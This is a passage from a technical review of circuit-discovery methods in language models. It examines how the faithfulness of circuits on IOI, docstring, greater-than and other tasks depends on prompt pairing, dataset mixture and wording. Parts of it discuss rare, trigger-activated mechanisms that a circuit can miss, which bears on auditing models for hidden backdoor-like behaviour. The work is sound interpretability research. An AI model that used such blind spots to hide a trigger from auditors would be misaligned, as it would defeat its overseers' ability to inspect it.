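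The failures could also come from the corrupted prompts. In five of the ten worst pairs, the corrupted prompt is "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to", which most people would complete with "them". The circuit's top prediction is "them" in all five, and in eight of the ten pairs overall. The corrupted prompt's own answer seems to be reaching the output through the parts outside the circuit. Those parts evidently affect the output, but they need not be mechanisms that activate only when a prompt mentions a kiss or a necklace.

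In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted prompt, which defines a function with parameters called "file", "filename" and "files". In all seven, the circuit predicts "file", a word that doesn't appear in the clean prompt. The word can only have reached the output through edges outside the circuit, so the circuit leaves out something that can strongly affect the prediction. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso say this missing part perhaps activates only on certain inputs. However, the seven pairs are closer to one observation than to seven, because the design combines each corrupted prompt with 1,000 clean ones. The two researchers looked for a general pattern in the bad docstring inputs but could not confirm one statistically.

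The worst cases for greater-than were predictable. The starting year in a corrupted prompt always ends in 01, which allows almost any continuation, while a clean prompt with the year 1694 allows only 95 to 99. If the model spread its probability evenly over the valid continuations and the corrupted prompt's answer completely replaced the clean one, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3.0, for 1694, but only ln(98/67), or about 0.4, for 1732. The same amount of leakage from the corrupted prompt therefore raises the divergence more when the clean starting year is late in the century. Eight of the ten worst pairs start in 1694 and the other two in 1788. The circuit's top prediction still matches the model's in all ten.

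### What a percentile bound covers

A high percentile of a sample is only an estimate of the true one, and it may be too low. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore prove a bound that comes with a known level of confidence. Let $x_p$ be the true value below which a fraction $p$ of all divergences lie. Draw $n$ independent samples, sort them from smallest to largest, and let $\hat x_p$ be the one in position $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n\rceil$, where $\epsilon$ is a small safety margin. Then

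$$\Pr(\hat x_p \ge x_p) = F_{\mathrm{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n\rceil - 1;\ n,\ p\big)$$

where $F_{\mathrm{Binom}}(k; n, p)$ is the probability of at most $k$ successes in $n$ trials that each succeed with probability $p$. Here a success is a sample that falls below $x_p$. The bound fails only if so many samples fall below $x_p$ that even the one in the chosen position does.

One row of their table of sample sizes reads:

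| Percentile $p$ | Confidence | Margin $\epsilon$ | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.005 | 1,049 |

With 1,049 samples, the bound is the sixth-largest divergence (the 1,044th in ascending order). About ten samples should lie above the true 99th percentile. The bound is too low only if five or fewer do, which has a probability of just under 5%. This calculation works for a distribution of any shape, whereas the statistical check by Kramár and colleagues assumes that effects are roughly normal.

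The samples must be independent, and a million pairs made from 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts are not. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso cautiously count them as 1,000 samples. The confidence in the 99th percentile is then 93%, with the same margin.

A bound on the 99th percentile also places no limit on the worst 1% of cases. Bounding a higher percentile takes more samples, and the table lists 31,236 for the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005. No number of samples can bound the true maximum in this way, because an untested input could always give a larger value. The word "adversarial" may also overstate what the method does, since it samples at random and keeps the worst results instead of deliberately searching for bad inputs, as an attacker would.

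Like the earlier bound on how often a trigger occurs, this one applies only to the population the samples were drawn from. Every IOI sample contains one of eight objects, so the percentiles in the table would be the same even if a ninth object activated something outside the circuit. The authors expect larger discrepancies on untested inputs, and ask what would happen if Mary secretly planned to give someone an atomic bomb.

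### The same circuits with the original pairing

The original experiments on these circuits put tighter limits on which clean and corrupted prompts could be paired. In the IOI data, the two prompts in a pair had the same place and object and differed only in the names. In the greater-than data, they had the same event and century. Free pairing could combine a dispute that began in 1694 with a voyage that began in 1101.

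uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the free pairing on the grounds that the published explanation of IOI never mentions places or objects. If the explanation is complete, changing them should make no difference. This is a fair test of the explanation in words. It is less fair to the circuit, since the original corrupted prompts deliberately kept the context fixed so that the parts of the model that handle it would drop out. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation helps to define the task, and by that standard the free pairing sets the circuit a harder task than its discoverers did. Conmy and colleagues had suggested a constructive use for such changes: varying the corrupted data systematically to learn what different parts of a circuit do.

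Some of the published figures for the free pairing are also hard to reconcile. One of the worst IOI pairs has a divergence of 13.50 on a prompt where the model is nearly certain of "Allison", so the circuit would have to give "Allison" a probability of roughly one in a million. Yet the listed outputs show "Allison" as the circuit's most likely token, which must have a probability of at least one in 50,000 because there are only about 50,000 tokens. The other two tasks have similar mismatches. The listed outputs come from a separate run, which may have differed in some way from the one that produced the divergences. The results for the original pairing are safer evidence because their listed outputs and divergences are consistent.

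For that run, they drew a million pairs matched as in the original data:

| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The averages are much lower, especially for greater-than. Most of the divergence on typical pairs therefore seems to have come from the mixing. (The pairing may not be the only difference. The ten worst IOI prompts all say "went to the" in the first run and "had a lot of fun at the" in the second, and wording can affect which circuit a model uses.)

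The worst cases remain, and the IOI maximum is now about 15 standard deviations above the mean, compared with fewer than six before. One pair in a thousand has a divergence above 3.85. The circuit does well on most prompts and very badly on a few, which is much closer to the pattern a missed mechanism would produce.

In the worst listed IOI prompt, Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house, and the text ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model continues with "Stephen" and the circuit with "Jacob". In all ten listed pairs, the model picks the right name and the circuit repeats the giver's name. Four of the ten involve a kiss, three a necklace and one a ring, so romantic objects are more common here than in the first run.

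But they can't be the whole explanation. The corrupted prompt now contains the same object, so a component that responded only to the object would have the same activation in both prompts and could not cause the error. A component outside the circuit would have to respond to a combination, such as a kiss together with particular names.

Rachel is the giver in four of the ten pairs. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that responded to only one name in a similar task, and such a component might explain these four pairs even if romance plays no part. In three pairs, the first name in the corrupted prompt is also the giver's name in the clean prompt, which should be rare with randomly chosen names. For example, the corrupted prompt for Stephen and Jacob begins "Then, Jacob and Kelly", and the parts outside the circuit may have passed on "Jacob" from there. Ten examples are too few to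 choose between these explanations.

The greater-than circuit now looks very good, but the prediction that it would do worst on years such as 1694 no longer holds. The ten worst pairs start in 1520, 1580 or 1680. After 1520, the model's top predictions are 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. All of these are valid, and a divergence of 0.60 is small. Still, the model seems to rank round numbers higher after a round starting year, and the circuit only partly reproduces this. If so, this is a minor example of a mechanism that acts on a small share of the inputs and can't be seen in the average divergence of 0.08.

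The test was still stricter than the one Wang and colleagues had used. They replaced whole heads with averages, whereas uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso replaced edges with activations from single corrupted prompts. Miller and colleagues found that switching from averages to single prompts lowered the IOI circuit's faithfulness, and that some combinations of ablation settings put it above 100% or below 0%. Edge-level tests of the docstring circuit also gave much worse results with single prompts than with averages.

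### When an extreme score is an artefact

Miller and colleagues had also noticed that faithfulness varies widely between prompts. For the IOI circuit, faithfulness on the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and urged researchers to report the worst case as well.

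In 2026 Wu, Tonin and Cevher replied in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that most of the extreme scores are harmless. Their argument starts from the way the score is defined. The usual faithfulness score is a ratio $Q_{G'}/Q_G$, the circuit's change in the metric between the corrupted and the clean prompt divided by the full model's. Unfaithfulness is the distance of this ratio from 1:

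$$U=\left|1-\frac{Q_{G'}}{Q_G}\right|=\frac{|Q_G-Q_{G'}|}{|Q_G|}$$

The numerator of the unfaithfulness score is the gap between the circuit and the model, and the denominator is the size of the model's response. When the response is close to zero, even a small gap gives a very large score. For example, a gap of 0.5 gives an unfaithfulness of 10 when the model's response is 0.05, while a gap of 1 gives only 0.2 when the response is 5.

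Wu and colleagues checked this on subject–verb agreement, IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. They found a separate circuit for each prompt, so a poor score could not come from averaging over other prompts. Very high unfaithfulness still occurred, usually where $|Q_G|$ was close to zero, but the gap itself tended to be larger where the model responded strongly. On one agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, but adding more edges raised it to about 80.

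Wu and colleagues also offer a reason why circuits of a fixed size do worse on prompts with a weak response. When the response weakens, the most important edges lose more of their contribution than the minor ones. The minor edges then make up a larger share of the total, but the circuit leaves most of them out. They recommend treating prompts with a weak response more leniently when averaging over many prompts.

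This seems reasonable for judging a circuit overall, but it could lead us to dismiss the prompts that matter in a search for rare mechanisms. A model's response may be weak because a rare mechanism opposes the common one. In the invented network, changing the weight on $h_2$ from −20 to −7.8 makes the output on a triggered prompt 4 − 3.9 = 0.1. The circuit $\{h_1\}$ still outputs 4, so with an untriggered corrupted prompt its unfaithfulness is 39. The denominator is tiny, but the circuit has missed the effect of $h_2$. Looking at the gap between the two outputs as well as the ratio distinguishes a real omission from a score that is high only because the denominator is small. Here the gap is 3.9, almost as large as the usual response of 4.

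The KL divergence in uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso is not divided by the size of the model's response, so a small denominator can't inflate it. The model's response is also not weak on their worst IOI example. The model's logit for "Stephen" is at least 3.4 higher than its logit for "Jacob", while the circuit's logit for "Stephen" is at least 6.6 lower than its logit for "Jacob". The circuit prefers the wrong name by a wide margin, regardless of the normalisation used.

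KL divergence, however, becomes infinite if the circuit gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability under the model. Wu and colleagues report mainly logit and probability differences because this happened with Pythia-160M, where rounding turned very small probabilities into exact zeros. Their KL experiments led to qualitatively similar conclusions. A large divergence is also easier to reach when the model puts most of its probability on one token, because the circuit can then give that token a much lower probability. Ranking prompts by divergence therefore tends to pick out strong responses, unlike ranking by unfaithfulness, which tends to pick out weak ones.

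This could account for some of the romantic pattern. If GPT-2 Small predicts a name more confidently after "gave a kiss to", the same leak from the corrupted prompt would produce a larger divergence, even without a dormant component. Comparing the objects at equal model confidence would test this. To test the dormant-component hypothesis directly, one could take the prompts where the circuit outputs "Jacob" or "Rachel" and restore the clean activations of the missing parts one at a time until the circuit outputs the right name.

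## Changing the mixture and wording of the discovery dataset

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso kept each circuit fixed and varied the prompts they tested it on. Varying the prompts used for discovery can show how common a kind of input must be before a circuit covers it. Rai and colleagues tried this by mixing two tasks in known proportions.

### Two tasks in one dataset

They used four tasks. The first two were IOI and simple addition, such as "10 + 50 =". In the third, entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must say what one box contains. In the fourth, sequence completion, a list of names repeats several times and then breaks off, and the model must supply the next name.

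For each pair of tasks, Rai and colleagues built datasets of 600 examples in which the share of one task rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 10%. They scored the edges on each dataset with EAP-IG, kept the top 5% as the circuit, and tested it on 200 new prompts from each task separately. GPT-2 Small is accurate enough on only two of the tasks, IOI and sequence completion. Its circuits had these faithfulness scores:

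| Discovery data | Score on IOI | Score on sequence completion |
|---|---|---|
| IOI only | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Half and half | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Sequence completion only | −0.47 | 0.60 |

The circuit found on sequence completion alone does worse on IOI than the fully corrupted network. But when IOI prompts make up 30% of the data, the circuit's IOI score is 0.88 times that of the circuit found on IOI alone, and at 40% the two scores are equal.

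The smallest nonzero share was 10%, or 60 prompts out of 600. A trigger that occurs in one prompt in a thousand would be missing from more than half of datasets this size. Rare mechanisms therefore fall between 0 and 10%, where there are no measurements.

A rough calculation suggests what happens there. Suppose an edge matters only for IOI, where its average score is $s$, and IOI prompts make up a fraction $q$ of the data. Its average over the whole dataset is then $qs$. If the circuit keeps every edge with an average score above a cutoff $\theta$, it keeps this one only when

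$$q > \frac{\theta}{s}$$

An edge that scores five times the cutoff on IOI drops out when the share of IOI falls below 20%, and one that scores a hundred times the cutoff drops out below 1%. This calculation assumes a fixed cutoff, although the cutoff also changes with the mixture. The circuit would therefore lose a mechanism's edges gradually, starting with the weakest. This fits Rai and colleagues' remark that averaging may only partly recover mechanisms that few examples use. If a mechanism needs all of its edges to work, it could fail long before its strongest edge drops out.

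The size of the circuit also matters. Five per cent of GPT-2 Small's edges is about 1,600, whereas ACDC kept only 68 for the greater-than task. Keeping fewer edges raises the cutoff for inclusion, so a minority task would presumably need a larger share of the data for its edges to be included.

### Why a high score can hide a mixture

Arithmetic and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct need very different circuits, and neither circuit works for the other task. The table compares the results of EAP-IG with those of plain EAP:

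| Discovery data | Arithmetic, EAP-IG | Entity binding, EAP-IG | Arithmetic, EAP | Entity binding, EAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 | 0.92 | −0.13 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

With EAP-IG, the circuit from the mixed data scores 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the two dedicated circuits. Its edges suggest that it combines two circuits, although the scores alone could be mistaken for evidence that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% appear in both dedicated circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic one, 55% only in the entity-binding one and 2% in neither.

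Rai and colleagues found the same result with EAP-IG in all ten combinations of model and task pair they tried. No half-and-half circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. Exact patching of every edge, which was computationally feasible only for GPT-2 Small, gave a similar result.

Plain EAP did not always combine the tasks. Its mixed circuit for arithmetic and entity binding scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding, even though half of the examples were entity binding. So a mechanism can be common in the data but mostly missing from the circuit. Rai and colleagues report this exception and claim only that discovery can merge mechanisms without this being visible in the score.

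In these experiments, the low score of 0.08 was visible because each task had its own test set. A test set with the same mixture as the discovery data could hide such a failure. Take the arithmetic-only circuit found with EAP-IG and test it on prompts that are 90% arithmetic and 10% entity binding. If the full model's response is equally large on both tasks, the overall score is

$$0.9 \times 0.92 + 0.1 \times (-0.17) \approx 0.81$$

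This still clears the usual target of 80%, although the circuit is useless on one prompt in ten.

### Variants of a single task

Researchers are more likely to treat prompts that the model handles differently as one task than to mix arithmetic with IOI, which rarely happens by accident. To look for such cases, Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of their four tasks. Some changed the number of people or boxes, others changed the wording, and others replaced names with labels such as "Person X".

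They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task. A circuit failed to transfer if it scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than a margin for chance. To set the margin, they repeatedly resampled the 200 test prompts and measured how much the score of an unchanged circuit varied. The 136 pairs across the three models came out as follows:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
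|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One of the largest failures involves position in a list. Each prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit found on questions about the first object scores only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit found on questions about the eighth scores 0.93 there. (The first-object circuit's score on its own position is 0.93 in the main text but 0.80 in the full results table.) The eighth-object circuit does transfer to questions about the first object, scoring 1.22. A researcher who asked only about the first object would therefore get a circuit that seems to work but mostly fails at the end of the list.

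The counts in the table are less informative than this example because they don't distinguish large failures from small ones. For arithmetic, two pairs count as one-way even though no circuit falls more than about 0.03 short of the dedicated one. The criterion also favors higher scores even above 1, where 1 means a perfect match with the full model. The third and eighth positions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct count as a pair where neither circuit transfers, partly because the eighth-position circuit scores 0.96 on the third position and the dedicated circuit scores 1.08, even though 0.96 is closer to 1.

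Other failures are harder to dismiss. Replacing names with letters in IOI prompts breaks transfer in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit found on names scores 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the circuit found on letters. On names, the letter circuit scores 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit.

The margin for chance covers only the choice of test prompts. A different sample of discovery prompts might also have produced a different circuit, which could explain some of the smaller failures. When Rai and colleagues split the prompts of a single variant in half and found a circuit on each half, the edges of the two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The median is 0.54 for pairs of variants whose circuits transfer in both directions and 0.45 for pairs where neither circuit transfers. Most of the difference in edges between two variants may therefore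 come from sampling.

A circuit found on a pooled dataset can also do worse on part of that data than a circuit found on a narrower dataset. The standard IOI dataset mixes prompts that name the recipient first ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to") with prompts that name the giver first. With exact patching on GPT-2 Small, the circuit found on this mixture scores 0.94 on mixed test prompts and 0.95 on giver-first prompts, but only 0.57 on recipient-first prompts. The recipient-first prompts must carry little weight in the overall score, since it is so close to the giver-first score. Either there are few of them or the model's response to them is weak.

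A circuit found on giver-first prompts alone scores 0.93 on recipient-first prompts, so a missing mechanism is not the obvious explanation in this case. Pooling seems to have left out something that both narrower datasets captured, and it isn't clear why. Whatever the reason, the 0.57 can't be inferred from the score of 0.94.

### Wording can change the circuit

When a model handles a new wording, it might reuse the same components, use them differently or rely on others. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) set out these possibilities when they studied how far the IOI circuit generalises. Méloux and colleagues later found that paraphrasing the prompts could change a circuit dramatically. Wu, Tonin and Cevher investigated the cause in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*.

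One study found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, drawn from several templates for the same task. It made the circuits just large enough for their average unfaithfulness to fall below 0.2, then compared every pair. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates split into two groups, with circuits sharing many edges within a group and almost none between groups. The circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in the IOI and greater-than tasks.

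This is why averaging over many templates may not produce the circuit for a task. If two templates use nearly separate sets of edges, the average contains some edges from each, as in the mixture of arithmetic and entity binding. A template that makes up a small share of the data would lose its weaker edges first.

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. They wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly. Their method, ACC++, works backwards from the output:

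1. Find the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer.
2. For each attention head among them, score how much each earlier component contributed to the head's choice of which token to attend to.
3. Remove the highest-scoring contributions one by one until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become edges of the circuit.
4. Repeat the process for the heads that made those contributions.

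ACC++ also records the direction in the residual stream that carries each contribution, so two circuits with the same edges can still differ if those edges carry different signals.

Franco and colleagues then grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clearly separated families based on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, the groups followed the wording. Gemma-2 2B had no clean split, and circuits for prompts from the same template were barely more alike than circuits for prompts chosen at random. So a researcher can't assume that the prompt features that matter in one model are the right ones to vary in another.

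Even when circuits fall into separate families, a circuit from one can still be useful for the other. Rai and colleagues also compared the two name orders in GPT-2 Small, using EAP-IG. The giver-first circuit scored 0.55 on recipient-first prompts, close to the recipient-first circuit's 0.59, but the recipient-first circuit did much worse on giver-first prompts. Different edges can also perform the same computation, so low overlap alone doesn't prove that a model is computing something different.

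ACC++ has one advantage for finding rare mechanisms. Because it removes contributions instead of replacing them with activations from a corrupted prompt, a trigger that appears in both copies of a prompt can't cancel out. But Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model answered correctly. If a rare trigger makes the model answer wrongly, as $h_2$ does in the invented network, that rule excludes the prompts that would reveal it.

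They also summarise each family by its most typical member, the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. This gives a real circuit instead of an average of several, but a circuit with an unusual extra part is unlikely to be chosen.

### Consistent components, inconsistent neurons

These results seem to conflict with those of Li and Subramani, who found that the components shared by at least half of the examples make up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. The main reason is probably the size of the components counted. The 88.6% figure is for whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and their models have between 234 and 1,188 of these. When they repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons, which number in the hundreds of thousands, the median fell to 3.9%.

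The high figure for components also reveals little about any particular task, since many components recur because the model relies on them for almost everything. With EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks have an average Jaccard index of 0.56, and disabling another task's circuit lowers accuracy only 0.7 percentage points less than disabling the task's own. MLP blocks make up over 90% of the circuits in the two Gemma 2 models.

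In a related result, Franco and colleagues found that their families were less distinct when they compared components or edges alone, and most distinct when they included the direction of each signal. Two prompts can use different neurons within the same MLP block, and a list of blocks would not show this difference.

A coarse circuit may therefore contain the component behind a rare mechanism without revealing that the component has a second function. If a neuron that responds to a trigger sits inside an MLP block that every prompt uses, the block will be in the circuit. The circuit may even reproduce the neuron's effect in a faithfulness test, because the test leaves the whole block intact. But a researcher who explains the block by looking only at ordinary prompts will not learn about the trigger.

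Analyzing individual neurons brings back the problem of missing rarely used components. Li and Subramani's threshold of one half excludes a neuron that matters for only 1% of the prompts, however strong its effect. Lowering the threshold to 1% would include that neuron, but also any neuron that appeared in a few circuits by chance.

### How much a better score can stabilise

Some of the variation between circuits comes from sampling rather than from differences in mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues measured this variation by resampling the data, and Wu and colleagues designed CEAP to reduce it.

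CEAP changes how EAP-IG averages its gradients. As the input moves in small steps from the corrupted prompt $x^0$ to the clean prompt $x^m$, an activation $a$ passes through the values $a^0, a^1, \ldots, a^m$. EAP-IG multiplies the total change, $a^m - a^0$, by the average gradient, so every step counts equally. CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step:

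$$s_{\mathrm{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^k\big)$$

If an activation barely moves for most of the path and then changes quickly at the end, the gradients near the end are the ones that matter. EAP-IG gives them too little weight.

A small invented example shows how this can put two edges in the wrong order. Let the input $x$ move from 0 to 1, and let the metric be $M = a^2 + 0.8b$ with $a = x^2$ and $b = x$. Patching $a$ back to its corrupted value of 0 changes $M$ by 1, and patching $b$ changes it by 0.8, so $a$ should rank first. With very small steps, CEAP gives exactly these values. EAP-IG gives $b$ the correct 0.8 but gives $a$ only

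$$(1-0)\int_0^1 2x^2\,dx = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

so it ranks $b$ first. Wu and colleagues prove that when a function is a sum of separate branches, as in this example, the continuous version of CEAP always ranks the branches in the same order as exact patching. EAP-IG does not. Real transformers are more complicated than such a sum, so the proof supports CEAP without guaranteeing a correct ranking in them.

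CEAP was tested by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts each from a dataset of about 10,000 and finding a circuit on each sample. This was done separately for each template so that differences in wording would not be mistaken for sampling noise. Across three tasks and four models, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

A more stable score makes it easier to see which differences between datasets are real. But two templates can still have different circuits, and $h_2$ in the invented network still gets a score of 0 when the data lack the trigger, as it does with the other refinements of attribution patching.

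### Grouping the examples before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose to deal with mixtures by sorting the examples first, an approach they call data-driven circuit discovery. The version they test works as follows:

1. Score every edge on each example separately.
2. For each example, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs. This gives a long list of zeros and ones.
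3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the examples differ most.
4. Divide the examples into groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts nearby points together. A statistical rule chooses the number of groups by comparing the data with random points.
5. Average the scores within each group and build one circuit per group.

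Any division of the data into groups will produce several circuits, some of which will look different by chance. Rai and colleagues therefore also split the same examples at random into groups of the same sizes. On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion in GPT-2 Small, their method produced seven groups, each with examples from only one task. The IOI circuits worked on IOI prompts and scored near zero on almost all sequence-completion prompts, and the sequence-completion circuits did the reverse. The circuits from random groups worked on both tasks. The method also separated whole tasks in the two larger models.

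The results within a single task are less convincing. The method did separate the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. Four of these pairs also had a clear division in faithfulness, with each variant covered by a different circuit, and a fifth had a weaker division. Random grouping produced a division in two of the seven pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

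Rai and colleagues also had to give the algorithm the number of variants. When they used the statistical rule to set the number of groups instead, they typically got about ten groups for only two or three variants. Someone looking for an unknown mechanism wouldn't know the number of variants, so these results show what the method can do under favourable conditions. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

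Grouping prompts can help when averaging hides a mechanism, as it does for $h_2$ when corruption removes the trigger. If the method puts the triggered prompts in their own group, $h_2$ has an average score of 10 in that group and ranks above $h_1$.

In a real model, the compression step may lose a very rare group, because principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance. An edge marked in a fraction $p$ of the examples has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an edge used by half of them and about 0.0017 for an edge used by one in 600. If several edges always appear together, their variances add up along a shared direction, so a mechanism used by one example in 600 would need about 150 such edges to match the variance of a single edge used by half of the examples. Even then, k-means might put that one example in a larger group.

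The second step also discards the sign of each score. If a rare input makes the same edges push the answer in the opposite direction, it gets the same list of zeros and ones as an ordinary input.

Grouping only changes which scores the researcher averages together, so it can recover a mechanism only if some of those scores reflect it. If no example uses the mechanism, its edges score zero on every example, so their average is zero in any group. The same is true when the trigger is present in both the clean and the corrupted copy of every example.

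### Can a task have a complete circuit?

Wu and colleagues conclude from their results that a circuit covering a whole task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in endlessly many ways and different templates can use different circuits. In one published abstract they write that finding such a circuit "may be challenging", but in the abstract on the conference's website they call it impossible.

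They also worry about the consequences for controlling models. In one example, they patched a circuit found on one sentence to make the model favour plural verbs in another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. An intervention that works on the templates a researcher has tested may have the opposite effect on an untested one.

Training a model differently might make it use one circuit for all templates. Wu and colleagues tested this with sparse models, which are trained to have mostly zero weights. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The extra overlap may therefore arise only because sparser models have fewer parts and have to use each one for several purposes. The sparse models still had different circuits for different templates.

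"Impossible" is too strong a word for this evidence. An unlimited number of templates doesn't require an unlimited number of circuits. In GPT-2 Small, the agreement templates fell into just two groups, and the circuits that Rai and colleagues found for three wordings of an addition problem were almost interchangeable. A short list of circuits might cover every way of phrasing some tasks. But it is hard to know whether the list is complete, because the next template could always belong to a new group. That uncertainty is enough to undermine a claim that a circuit explains a task in general.

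In response, Rai and colleagues argue that a circuit should describe one mechanism and apply to the examples that use it, whatever task people assign those examples to. At the end of their paper, Wu and colleagues similarly propose defining a task as the set of inputs that engage the same circuit. *Query Circuits* goes further and traces a circuit for a single input, to explain why the model gave that answer.

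Defining circuits by mechanism avoids forcing unrelated computations into one explanation, and it seems the better way to describe what a model does. But if a task is whatever engages a given circuit, then the circuit covers its task by definition, and the empirical question becomes which inputs belong to the task. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign a new example to a group, so a user can't yet tell in advance whether a new prompt engages a known circuit. A prompt with an unknown trigger would count as a different task, so the description of the known circuit would remain correct while the model did something nobody had predicted.

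## Different circuits for the same computation, and parts that act only as backups

A model may have several routes to the same answer, and a search for a small circuit has to pick among them. Finding different circuits with two datasets therefore does not prove that each dataset revealed a mechanism the other missed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Bayat Makou and colleagues, provides the main evidence that this happens in trained language models.

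### Copying common and rare words

The main task is pure copying. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and should continue with the target. The corrupted prompt has new random words in place of the repeated five.

In four of the five conditions, all the words in a prompt come from one frequency band, based on how often they occur in the Pythia models' training text. Each band covers about a 3.5-fold range of frequencies. The fifth condition, a control, samples words in proportion to their frequency. Rare words tend to be longer, so the team matched word lengths across the bands. It ran ACDC three times for each condition, with fresh prompts each time, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

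The circuits are less specialised than their sizes suggest. In the four larger models, rarer words lead to larger circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the circuits keep 3.2% of the edges for the rarest of the four frequency bands and 2.5% for the most common. But much of the variation between circuits has nothing to do with frequency. In that model, circuits from two runs on the same band have an average Jaccard index of only 0.385, compared with 0.366 for runs on different bands. The gap between same-band and different-band averages is statistically reliable in all five models, but never exceeds 0.032.

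Bayat Makou and colleagues call the edges that appear in all five conditions the universal core. In Pythia-1.4B, the core alone has an accuracy of about 0.12, while the full circuits average 0.88. Edges that appear in at least three conditions close at least 99% of this gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The core contains most of the heads known to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word after it.

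### Do the extra edges help only their own band?

To test for real specialisation, the team added the edges specific to one band to the core and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition. If $\Delta_{b\to b'}$ is the gain on condition $b'$ from the edges of condition $b$, the transfer efficiency is

$$\mathrm{TE}(b)=\frac{\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{b'\neq b}\Delta_{b\to b'}}{\Delta_{b\to b}}$$

A value of 1 means the edges raise accuracy as much on the other conditions as on their own, and a value near 0 means they raise it only on their own. The averages ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest. In the largest model, the edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010.

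The study describes the added edges as those found in only one condition. But in every model, adding them closes the whole gap between the core and the full circuit on the home condition, which suggests that the test added all the edges outside the core. If so, the test compares complete circuits across conditions. The conclusion still holds on average, since the circuits in Pythia-1.4B have an accuracy of 0.88 on their home condition and 0.86 on the others.

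However, the average hides a difference between the two directions of transfer. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on the two rarer bands reach 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits found on the common bands reach only 71.7% on the rarer ones. A discovery dataset built from common words therefore relies on the weaker direction. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, because the larger circuits for rare words contain most of the edges in the smaller circuits for common words. That is plausible, but the smaller circuits still lack something needed for the rarer words, since the full model gets at least 92.9% on every band.

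When the transfer test was repeated on subject–verb agreement, transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99 across three length-matched bands, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

### Swapping activations between bands

Another test, an interchange intervention, does not rely on ACDC's circuits. It runs the model on a prompt from one band but replaces the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band. If the two bands use the same internal format, the model should output the second prompt's target. In the four larger models, it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. On average, the success rate for swaps between bands was within 0.4 percentage points of the rate for swaps within a band.

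These figures come from whichever layer gave the best result, which was layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B. By that layer, the last position probably already holds the answer. The swaps are therefore good evidence that the bands represent the answer in the same way, but weaker evidence that they compute it in the same way.

### A task with two different rules

Finding no specialisation is weak evidence of its absence if the tests could not have detected it. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicates whether the model should copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

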